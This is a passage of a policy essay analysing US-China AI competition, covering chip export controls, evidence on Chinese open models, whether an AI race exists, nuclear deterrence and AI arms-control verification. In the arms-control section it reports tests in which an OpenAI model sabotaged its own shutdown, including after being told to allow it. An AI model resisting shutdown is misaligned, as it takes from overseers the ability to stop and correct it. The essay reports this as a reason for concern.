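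The restrictions of late 2026 provide a more specific test. Moonshot rents computing power to train its models and prefers overseas providers, according to *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026). The company expects that losing access to them entirely would at least double its usual six months between major releases, delaying the successor to July's Kimi K3 from about January 2027 to mid-2027. If Washington enforces the rule on remote access and the new model still arrives on time and performs well, supporters of controls will have overestimated the rule's effect.

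Z.AI's delay is weaker evidence. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. The rule took effect on November 19, when training for a November release should have been nearly finished, so it probably did not start the delay, though it may lengthen it. American companies' earlier measures against distillation could have contributed.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pointed out that China bought few of the chips it was allowed to buy. After Trump met Xi in November, Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tried to build its own chips, and guessed that it was "many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The low orders don't necessarily mean that Chinese companies no longer need Nvidia, because Beijing was holding back their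 imports. By late October, sellers in mainland China were asking about three times as much for a server with eight H200s as a year before, which suggests that buyers wanted more than they could get.

This choice supports Pottinger's view that lifting the controls would not end Beijing's drive for self-reliance, and it also supports Huang's view that a protected market helps Huawei. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Washington's controls and Beijing's instructions to buyers both contributed, but nobody has shown how much of the fall each caused.

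### Did the controls encourage open Chinese models?

Controls may also have changed how Chinese companies develop AI. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, argue that developers who fear losing access to foreign technology have more reason to use models that they can download, change and run themselves. They test this with data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A programmer who wants to work on someone else's project makes a copy called a fork, so the number of forks roughly indicates interest in the project.

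The study looks at the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the new export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. It compares the change in forks by Chinese developers with the change in forks by American developers, then checks whether the difference is larger for language model projects than for other software. Forks of language model projects rose by 0.143 a week per project in China and by 0.012 in the United States, a difference of about one fork per project every eight weeks.

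The way Jin and colleagues assign forks to countries is a serious weakness. They do not know where most programmers live, so they count every fork made before 18:00 as Chinese and every later one as American. GitHub's public records use universal time. If the study does too, its "Chinese" hours include the whole working day in India and most of Europe, and the morning in New York. A rise in European interest would then look like a Chinese response to American policy.

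The CHIPS Act is also an odd test of how China responds to losing chips, because it mainly paid companies to build factories in the United States. The effect of the December 2024 controls is hard to separate from that of DeepSeek's V3 model, which came out about three weeks later. A popular new model would have led programmers to make more forks even without any change in the rules.

The study also finds that, relative to Americans, Chinese researchers published more papers on using compute efficiently after 2022. But it compares the number of papers instead of the share of each country's papers on that subject. China's total output of AI research was growing quickly, so the number would probably have risen even if researchers' interests had stayed the same.

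Jin and colleagues report associations and do not claim to have proved that the controls caused the change. Their work makes it plausible that controls encouraged open models in China, which would be a drawback for Americans who worry about the worldwide spread of Chinese AI. It does not show that Chinese AI is stronger than it would have been without controls, and it provides very little evidence about Huawei, since copying software does not show progress in making chips.

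### Why the main question is hard to settle

The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because we can't observe how China would have developed if it could buy any chip it wanted. Comparing China before and after the October 2022 controls also captures the effects of the AI boom that followed ChatGPT's release the next month, while a comparison with the United States is distorted by large differences in investment.

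The comparison is harder because Beijing's push for self-reliance began before the controls, which at most sped it up. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and its Five-Year Plans of 2016 and 2021 made technological self-reliance a national priority. Opponents of controls can answer that Washington had already made self-reliance more urgent by restricting sales to the Chinese companies ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, but those restrictions cannot explain the 2014 fund or the 2016 plan.

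Airliners offer a rough comparison, because the United States sold them to China freely. China bought hundreds of Boeing aircraft and still spent more than a decade developing a competitor, the C919, which flies with Western engines. Access to American aircraft did not remove China's wish to replace them, but it may have made doing so less urgent, since Chinese airlines could keep buying from Boeing and Airbus in the meantime.

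The evidence on the controls' near-term effect is stronger than the evidence on their long-term effect. Chinese developers complain of a shortage, rent chips abroad, and pay very high prices for the few H200s they can get, which suggests that compute matters. How much the controls have helped Huawei is much less certain, because Beijing would have supported the company anyway and its factories still limit its output. Anyone who expects the most important advances in AI within a few years therefore has good reason, on the present evidence, to favour controls. In a contest lasting decades, what Huawei might become matters more, but the data so far don't show how much weight to give it.

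### What the controls cost

American companies lose sales because of the controls. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York studied export controls from before the AI chip rules and found that the affected American suppliers together lost about $130 billion in market value and mostly failed to replace their lost Chinese customers. Nvidia has less of this problem while AI chips are scarce.

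China's control of critical minerals is a greater danger, because Beijing can use it against industries unrelated to AI. On December 3, 2024, the day after Washington extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use gallium in radar and fast electronics, germanium in infrared lenses and optical fibre, and antimony in ammunition and flame retardants. China produces nearly all of the world's newly refined gallium.

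The direct loss to the American economy may be small. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion, or about one ten-thousandth. Many more factories depend on rare earths. After China began to require export licences for several of them, Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week in May 2025 because it could not get enough magnets. Beijing introduced those licences in response to Trump's tariffs, not the chip controls, but it could use them to retaliate against the controls too.

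China suspended the ban on the three minerals during the truce of late 2025. The suspension was due to end in late November 2026, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened countermeasures over the new rule on remote access, according to China Money Network. The two governments also had until January 10 to extend their trade truce. Such threats can limit how strictly the United States enforces its controls, as the 2025 truce over the Entity List showed.

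China's mineral restrictions encourage the United States to build its own industry, just as American chip controls may encourage China to build one. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. If chip controls will make Huawei stronger, mineral controls should also make American refiners stronger. Refining is easier to copy than chipmaking, but new mines and plants still take years to build. Until they open, Beijing can harm the United States faster than Washington can reduce the harm.

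## Is there a race that one country can win?

Costs like these are easiest to justify if AI is a race in which the first country to finish gains a permanent advantage over its rival. AI is such a race only if China is pursuing the same goal, a lead lasts, and the leader can use it decisively.

### What Beijing is aiming at

Americans who talk of a race usually mean a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at every mental task. Chan (2026), a specialist on Chinese technology at Brookings, told the House Select Committee in April that Chinese policymakers instead want AI to make the whole economy more productive. Through programmes such as the "AI Plus" initiative, they aim to put it into factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. In June, on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), he called China "AI-pilled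 but not AGI-pilled".

Chinese documents mostly support his view. The AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, none of which gave one country permanent control over the others. The Five-Year Plan released in March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but doesn't commit to a particular one. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", so officials who use it may not mean AGI as Americans understand it.

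Spending supports the same conclusion. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone. A state effort to reach AGI by American methods would probably require pooling the country's chips for a single project, which Beijing has not done.

There is also evidence that parts of China want AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI have all said they want it. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development of general AI. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks it must be able to act in the physical world, so he is pursuing it by another route. An American analyst looking only for huge data centres could miss such work. Most of this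 evidence fits the view of an unnamed Chinese academic, who told a meeting in Tokyo that the big companies were pursuing AGI but that the idea was not driving party policy (Kulacki, 2025, *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*).

It is harder to tell whether Beijing has chosen this course or lacks the means for another. Chan attributes it partly to shortages of chips and capital. If the shortages explain most of it, China might start racing once it had enough chips, and its present restraint would result from the American controls. Chan describes one Chinese effort as "Manhattan Project-like", but its purpose is to make China self-sufficient in semiconductors. That is consistent with wanting only industrial independence or with planning to race later.

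Beijing's conduct in late 2026 fits Chan's reading better. It left hundreds of thousands of H200s in storage in Hong Kong while Chinese developers complained of a shortage. If Beijing had expected a lead of a few months to decide the race, it would probably have let the chips in. It could still change its mind and has enough control over Chinese companies to redirect them quickly.

### Where the idea of a race came from

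Some critics think American companies promoted the race for their own benefit. Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American companies would help Chinese ones. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that said a California bill on AI safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI".

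This history is a good reason to judge Beijing's aims by Chinese budgets and documents instead of by the statements of American executives. The executives' motives do not make their claims false, and China did adopt a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030.

Describing AI development as a race could also help create one. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

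### How long a lead lasts

A lead could grow quickly if AI does the work of AI researchers. Today, people choose experiments, write the code and interpret the results. Once a model can do this work well, a company can do more research by running more copies of it, and each improved model speeds up work on the next. IAPS expects that the first group to automate this research could turn a small lead into a very large one.

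Suppose an American company automates its research six months before a Chinese rival and then works five times as fast. During those six months, it makes as much progress as it would once have made in two and a half years. The Chinese company is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in ability is five times as large. Most analysts measure the American lead in months, so they would see no change.

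How much automated researchers speed up AI progress depends on whether discoveries get harder to make, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) treat as a key uncertainty in *Against racing to AGI*. If each gain in efficiency takes much more work than the last, automated researchers may do little more than keep progress from slowing. A shortage of chips could also limit progress, since automated researchers need computing power both to run and to test their ideas. That would favour the United States, which has far more computing power, and would make chip controls more important than they are while people do most of the research.

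Copying works in the other direction, and published research makes it easier. Chan notes that in 2022 Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and that American researchers recognise their published work as original. DeepSeek, for example, described a way for a model to relate the words in a long text to one another with less computation, and Z.AI adopted it. Publication also helps American companies, so it narrows the gap only when the leader reveals more in its own research than it learns from others' research.

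Open weights save followers even more work, because they can start from a finished model. But most of the best American models are closed, and the most popular open models are Chinese. Open weights therefore now do more to help Chinese developers keep up with one another, and the rest of the world follow, than to reduce the American lead. Followers can still copy some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, though Chan thinks this can improve a weaker model only up to a point.

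The theft of an AI model could erase a country's lead at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which only the top level can stop a well-resourced government that makes the theft a priority. In 2025, AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three. A thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model and enough skilled people to improve it.

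A company can prevent distillation by keeping its best model to itself, but it earns nothing from selling access. Withholding the model becomes more attractive if its most valuable use is to build its successor. If American companies did this, the American lead would be hard for outsiders to see or copy.

Since 2023 the best released Chinese models have usually stayed within about eight months of the best American ones, which suggests that copying has roughly kept pace with discovery. But for most of that period, people still did nearly all AI research. Amodei says AI began to speed up its own development only in the summer of 2026, so the past few years are a weak guide to the next few.

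### What a lead could win

Even a long lead might not be decisive, though Aschenbrenner thinks it would be. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his prediction that a lead of "mere months" could be enough during a rapid burst of progress, and that the resulting military advantage would hold "even against nuclear deterrents". According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a country with such an advantage could replace anarchy between states with a hierarchy that it ruled. Realist theories, which assume anarchy, would then no longer describe the world.

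The political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear weapons make it unlikely that one country can win. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he gives the example of North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, it would have been almost helpless against a determined great power. Now the United States cannot safely invade it, despite having far more tanks and warheads. By the same reasoning, AI could make one country immensely rich without enabling it to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

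Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger opponent.

To escape this, a country would have to take away its rival's ability to hit back after a surprise attack, known as its second-strike capability. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to do this on the podcast 80,000 Hours: destroy all the weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build defences that stop nearly every missile.

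Submarines are hard to find because an attacker has to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, mainly by sound, since seawater blocks radar. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could add decoys and jam the sensors. American forces were fairly good at tracking Soviet submarines for part of the Cold War, partly because the submarines had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy therefore accepts that a country may sometimes have a temporary advantage.

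The attacker also needs nearly perfect results. Suppose it has an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of six submarines. The chance of destroying all six is 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or about 74 percent, which leaves about a one in four chance that at least one survives, perhaps with dozens of warheads or more. If the defender also has 100 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37 percent. Better AI would raise these odds, but Fearon points out that nobody could test the whole attack beforehand, so a leader would have little reason to trust a computer's estimate that it would work.

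He gives similar reasons for doubting that missile defence could be complete. If a country feared such a defence, it could deliver its bombs in other ways, such as by smuggling them into enemy cities in advance. Worry about American missile defences seems to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo.

Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, replies that these obstacles are mostly matters of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence runs out of money first. If AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000, the defence would win. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s a country with a large AI lead could afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, radar satellites to find launchers and submarines, and underwater drones to track the submarines, while its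 rival would still be paying the old prices for new missiles.

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold, but in his example the interceptor becomes a hundred times cheaper. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and administration account for roughly half to two-thirds of spending, so if AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. He expects further savings in production and parts, because much of the price of a specialised component pays for design and testing. A tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor's cost down to that of the missile. The defender could also add cheap decoys or deliver its weapons without missiles.

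The other obstacle is time. Factories must build a weapon and soldiers must learn to use it, however good the design, so Fearon expects a delay between idea and use in almost every case. During that delay, a rival can spread out its forces and add weapons. A country with strong manufacturing might gain more from AI designs than the country that produced them, and China is well placed to do so. Chan reports that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. American companies that lead in robot software may struggle to match that output.

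The case for deterrence is weakest if AI improves quickly. Lalwani said that extremely fast improvement "could really change the calculus", because the rival might not have time for countermeasures. The value of a lead therefore depends on how fast it grows. Fearon objects that if we may assume AI has any power we can imagine, including control over people's minds, racing makes no sense either, since nobody could trust their own government with it. This is a fair reply to the wildest scenarios, but it doesn't address an AI that finds submarines well enough to tempt a leader to strike first in a crisis.

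Deterrence also protects Taiwan and Japan less than it protects the American and Chinese homelands. Fearon thinks better targeting could help China disable US forces early in an attack on Taiwan. A lead might still decide who controls the island even if it could never bring world domination, so both governments have reason to want one.

### If winning does not mean domination

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how doubts about domination affect the choice to race. Two countries each decide whether to race. At first, a country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. With these payoffs, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

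They lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because winning may not bring domination, and the score when both countries race from 2 to 1, because a race makes disasters more likely. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on these numbers racing is never worse than holding back. Both choices score 3 if the rival holds back, and racing scores 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Their argument therefore depends on their further claim that racing makes a rival more likely to race. If that is true, an American decision to race could turn a result worth 3 into one worth 1. The claim is plausible if Chan is right about Beijing, and matters much less if China would race anyway.

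With no single race to win, the United States and China may each lead in different areas of AI. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, argues in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that this is the most plausible outcome. The United States has the best models and far more computing power. China may do better at spreading cheap models abroad and at building AI into machines and factories. Kahl calls the result "asymmetric" bipolarity, meaning two leading powers with different strengths.

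In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five races. Four are to innovate, to use AI in national security, to use it in the economy, and to shape the technology other countries adopt. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which Kahl thinks both countries should avoid. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), Kahl said that the United States was ahead at the frontier but that most of the other contests were much closer or favoured China. He also wrote that H200 sales could strengthen China where it is already strong, so his view does not lead to Huang's policy.

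Kahl's argument assumes that a lead in one race doesn't produce a lead in the others. That has been true so far, because better chatbots can't build factories. But if an AI could design a factory, run its robots and negotiate its exports, a country could use its lead in models to get ahead in the other races. So people who expect superintelligence soon can accept Kahl's description of 2026 and still believe that one race matters more than the others.

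### Which approach fits which future

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the US government, tried to plan for this uncertainty. Their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether rivals can easily catch up, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds. The table's last column is an inference, because Sullivan and Feldman do not sort policies into confrontation, engagement and accommodation.

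| World | Superintelligence? | Catching up | China racing? | What Sullivan and Feldman suggest | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Hard | Yes | Strictest controls, perhaps a new Manhattan Project, and talks on losing control of AI | Confrontation, with some engagement |
| 2 | Yes | Hard | No | Guard the lead, slow down for safety, earn other countries' trust | Denial of key technology, with accommodation's reassurance |
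| 3 | Yes | Easy | Yes | Race defensively, strengthen defences, work with China to keep AI from terrorists | Engagement on shared dangers |
| 4 | Yes | Easy | No | Use a brief lead to build defences, or consider holding back | Engagement or accommodation |
| 5 | No | Hard | Yes | Long-term research, export controls and wide use of AI | A milder confrontation |
| 6 | No | Hard | No | Use a comfortable lead for safety and prosperity | Any of the three at low risk |
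| 7 | No | Easy | Yes | Spread American systems abroad, with less use for controls | Engagement through trade, for competitive ends |
| 8 | No | Easy | No | Compete for customers, as with mobile networks | Engagement through trade, or accommodation |

Confrontation works best when catching up is hard and China is racing. If catching up is easy, the value of chip controls depends on why. They would be nearly useless if China had good chips of its own, but could still delay China if it were catching up through theft or distillation.

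In the worlds where China holds back, it may not do so for long. Sullivan and Feldman expect that if the United States reached superintelligence, Beijing would start racing almost "overnight". World 2, where China isn't racing, would then become World 1, where it is, and an American government that had relaxed its security would regret it. But the United States could also provoke China into racing by treating it as if it already were.

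Their framework leaves out the question Fearon raises. It assumes that with superintelligence "even a narrow lead could prove decisive", so it omits the case in which superintelligence arrives and nuclear deterrence survives. In that case, an American lead would still bring wealth and influence, but losing it would not threaten the country's survival. Accommodation would look much safer than it does in the table, and a Manhattan Project would be much harder to justify.

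Sullivan and Feldman advise the government to plan for the world it thinks most likely, insure against the worst ones and notice which policies it can reverse. That advice is hard to apply to chip sales. If Washington refuses a sale today, it can still approve it next year, but it cannot take back chips once they are delivered. This favours refusing while the future is unclear. Huang would answer that a refusal may also be hard to reverse, because a customer who has rebuilt its software around Huawei's chips may not switch back.

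## Can the two countries make AI agreements that hold?

If superintelligence is close and China is racing, Sullivan and Feldman want Washington to work with Beijing on keeping AI under control and away from terrorists. That advice is useful only if the two governments can make promises that last. None of their meetings on AI has produced a signed agreement. They have made some promises in public statements, but their officials don't always describe those promises the same way.

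| Meeting | Result on AI | Who has stated it |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials exchanged views on AI's risks | Both governments, in separate statements |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in matching words |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump and Xi discussed safety standards | No agreement to state |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in nearly the same words |
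| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans will take part in any major military action that uses AI | Treasury Secretary Bessent; Xinhua's account of the meeting omits it |

### The talks of 2024

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to US limits on China's access to technology. The two sides held no second round before Biden left office.

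At a summit in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and each government included this in its own account of the meeting. This is the clearest AI commitment the two countries share, but it is narrow. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Patricia Kim describes it as a pledge to exclude AI from nuclear command and control, but the wording doesn't go that far. A government could keep the promise and still use AI to read radar data, warn the president of incoming missiles and recommend a response, leaving only minutes for a human to decide.

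R. David Edelman, a former White House official, describes in the same Brookings collection how unofficial talks helped lead to the commitment. Around 2020, serious defence officials in each capital suspected that the other country was putting AI in or near control of its nuclear weapons. Official contact on the subject had stopped, so scholars and former officials met instead. Participants in these "Track 2" talks could not commit their governments, but they could discuss what the technology did and how each country used it, then tell their governments what the other side might accept. Officials later built on these talks through quiet diplomacy to reach a commitment.

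Edelman thinks the method could work for other technologies. Brookings had run talks on military AI with Tsinghua University since 2019, so it has some interest in his account being right. Edelman also doesn't show how much the private meetings changed the leaders' minds. But his account explains how two governments that were barely talking could agree on a sentence about nuclear weapons, a subject Beijing had long avoided.

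### Three summits in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed shared AI safety standards in Beijing in May but signed nothing. According to the US trade representative, chip controls never came up (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*).

The September summit produced more. AI was on the agenda when Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng held trade talks in New York on September 20, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also planned, but had not yet signed, a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

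*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again "by November", while Beijing described an "AI Dialogue" that would meet "in November". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement didn't use the term. The difference matters little in itself, but it is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

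The channel still lacked basic rules in mid-November. Public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A Chinese commentary, Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, called for the November talks to agree on a definition of "major risk", which incidents each country must report, how quickly, and what would happen if it failed to report them. Bessent had a lighter agenda and expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

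On November 20, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention this. It reports only that Xi said the two countries should coordinate on AI's safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control. Bessent may well be right, since a short official summary can leave things out, but there is little to hold China to until it states the promise itself. The wording is also loose, because "major" could exclude a drone strike, and an action might not count as "autonomous" if a person merely approves whatever the software recommends.

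The two governments also describe the wider relationship differently, so each can endorse a "constructive" one while expecting different things from it. Xi said in Shenzhen that he and Trump had established a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and Xinhua reports that the two sides will draw up a plan to build it. Xi uses "strategic stability" to describe the whole relationship, though in nuclear strategy it usually means that neither country would gain by striking first. Chinese officials generally take "respect" to include American restraint over Taiwan. Bessent spoke of a constructive relationship based on "balance and reciprocity", which fits his complaints about the trade deficit.

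On October 8, China's foreign ministry declined to say when the US-China AI dialogue would meet or who would attend, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, mainly to settle tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. As of December 9, that meeting had not taken place.

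### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that a treaty limiting AI would bind only the United States, because American courts and agencies enforce treaties, whereas the Chinese Communist Party can ignore any rule it has signed. They also think Beijing wants limits because it is behind and could catch up by speeding up while everyone else slows down.

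They add that AI is not the kind of thing arms control was designed for. Inspectors can count missiles, but the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and plan a phishing campaign at noon, with no change that an inspector could see. Their historical examples are Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty, Soviet cheating during the Cold War, and "Atoms for Peace", an American programme of the 1950s that spread civilian nuclear technology and helped some countries build weapons. They would instead have the United States deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and skilled people. (Anthropic's Claude wrote most of the section that contains the argument about verification, as a footnote discloses.)

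The claim that Beijing wants to slow American companies down is hard to reconcile with its recent response to the AI industry's own proposal for a slowdown, which Stan reports it dismissed as fearmongering. China may have objected because some supporters of a slowdown also wanted to keep the chip controls. Whether a limit would help China also depends on its terms. A ceiling on computing power set above China's level but below America's would restrict only the United States, while a freeze on both countries' chips would preserve the American lead.

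The history is less one-sided than Dodge and Hochberg suggest. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let inspectors watch. Russia later broke the treaty by developing a banned missile, and the United States withdrew in 2019. Although the treaty eventually failed, it kept a whole class of weapons out of Europe for about two decades.

Dodge and Hochberg also think hardware is too hard to monitor for a treaty, yet their alternative depends on controlling the same hardware. They can partly answer that export controls work on sellers outside China, whereas a treaty would require inspectors inside it. Controls can also be useful even if they leak, while one secret data centre might defeat a treaty. But by the estimates they cite, the United States has only five to ten years before it loses control of the main inputs. If those estimates are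 right, Washington will have less to bargain with afterwards, so their argument against a treaty now could be a reason to seek one before then.

Their case is weakest on the danger of losing control of AI. They cite tests in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and in seven of 100 when the testers had told it to allow the shutdown. They conclude that the spread of powerful AI needs controlling. But even if export controls left China with no chips, an American model that resists its operators would still be dangerous.

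Many advocates of talks are not asking for a treaty. When asked at a Brookings discussion in October 2026 whether arms control suited AI at this stage, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, replied, "The short answer is no." China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he thought the two countries saw the risks too differently and lacked the necessary data. He preferred to discuss standards and principles. Someone can therefore accept much of what Dodge and Hochberg say about treaties and still want the two governments to talk.

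### What inspectors could check

A binding limit on AI would probably apply to compute, because chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Each country would declare how many advanced chips it had and where they were, and inspectors would compare those declarations with factory and import records. TSMC's records would cover most American AI chips, but China would have to open its own factories to inspectors, and smuggled chips might not appear in any record. Estimates of smuggling vary so widely that inspectors could miss an entire undeclared cluster.

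The next step would be to search for hidden data centres by their use of power. An H200 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The 80,000 H200s that could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 37 days would need about 112 megawatts, as much as a large steelworks. Satellites can spot the substations and cooling equipment. A cheating government could instead use 10,000 chips, which need only 14 megawatts and would be easier to hide among ordinary factories. The run would then take more than nine months, so inspections could slow cheating even when they failed to detect it.

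Counting the chips at a declared site does not show whether they are being used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would give inspectors a record of the training. The inspectors would then rerun small parts of the training to see whether it produced those snapshots. This requires chips that their owners cannot tamper with, and each government would worry that the inspectors were stealing its methods.

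Better training methods would also weaken any limit on computing power for training over time. If they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a training run at the limit could produce a model that would have needed nine times the limit when it was set.

Finished models and software are much harder to control. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Inspectors could not confirm that a government had deleted every copy, or that a weapon that now requires human approval would still require it during a war, and they cannot inspect intentions at all.

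### Promises that need little checking

How much inspection an agreement needs depends on what a country could gain by breaking it. Suppose cheating brings a gain *G*, the chance of being caught is *p* and the punishment is a loss of *L*. Cheating is worthwhile if *G* is larger than *p* × *L*. If the gain is 10 and the loss is 20, inspectors need a better than even chance of catching the cheater to deter cheating. If a country gains nothing by cheating, it will keep the agreement without inspectors.

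| Promise | Possible gain from secretly breaking it | Inspection needed |
|---|---|---|
| Share ways of testing models | Keeping a useful method to oneself | Very little |
| Warn the other country of dangerous incidents | Avoiding embarrassment or hiding a weakness | Little, if both fear a mistaken war |
| Keep nuclear decisions human | Faster retaliation | Little, unless a country fears a disarming strike |
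| Keep humans involved in major military action | Speed in battle | A great deal, and mostly impossible |
| Limit the training of new models | Perhaps a large military or economic lead | A great deal, and partly possible |

The promise about nuclear weapons is one of the easier ones to keep because neither leader wants a computer to start a war by mistake. But it could still fail. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could help launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead. If AI made submarines and mobile launchers easier to find, a government might again want an automatic response.

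Limits on superintelligence are at the other extreme. A government that expected a decisive strategic advantage would see an enormous gain in cheating and, because of Patell and Guest's "power shift" problem, might not fear punishment. Such an agreement would hold only if inspectors were almost certain to catch a violation early. Nothing the two countries have agreed to comes close to giving inspectors that ability.

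An incident channel requires little inspection, but it works only if both governments answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defence secretary. An AI channel could fail in the same way during a crisis over Taiwan. It is more likely to work for an incident that embarrasses neither government much, such as a criminal's AI agent attacking banks in both countries.

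### Talks alongside export controls

The events of 2026 test whether Washington can restrict chips and negotiate about AI at the same time. It kept its main controls all year and tightened some of them. The Commerce Department announced the rule on remote access three days before the Shenzhen summit. Xi still met Trump at the airport, a gesture he had made for no other foreign leader since taking power, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

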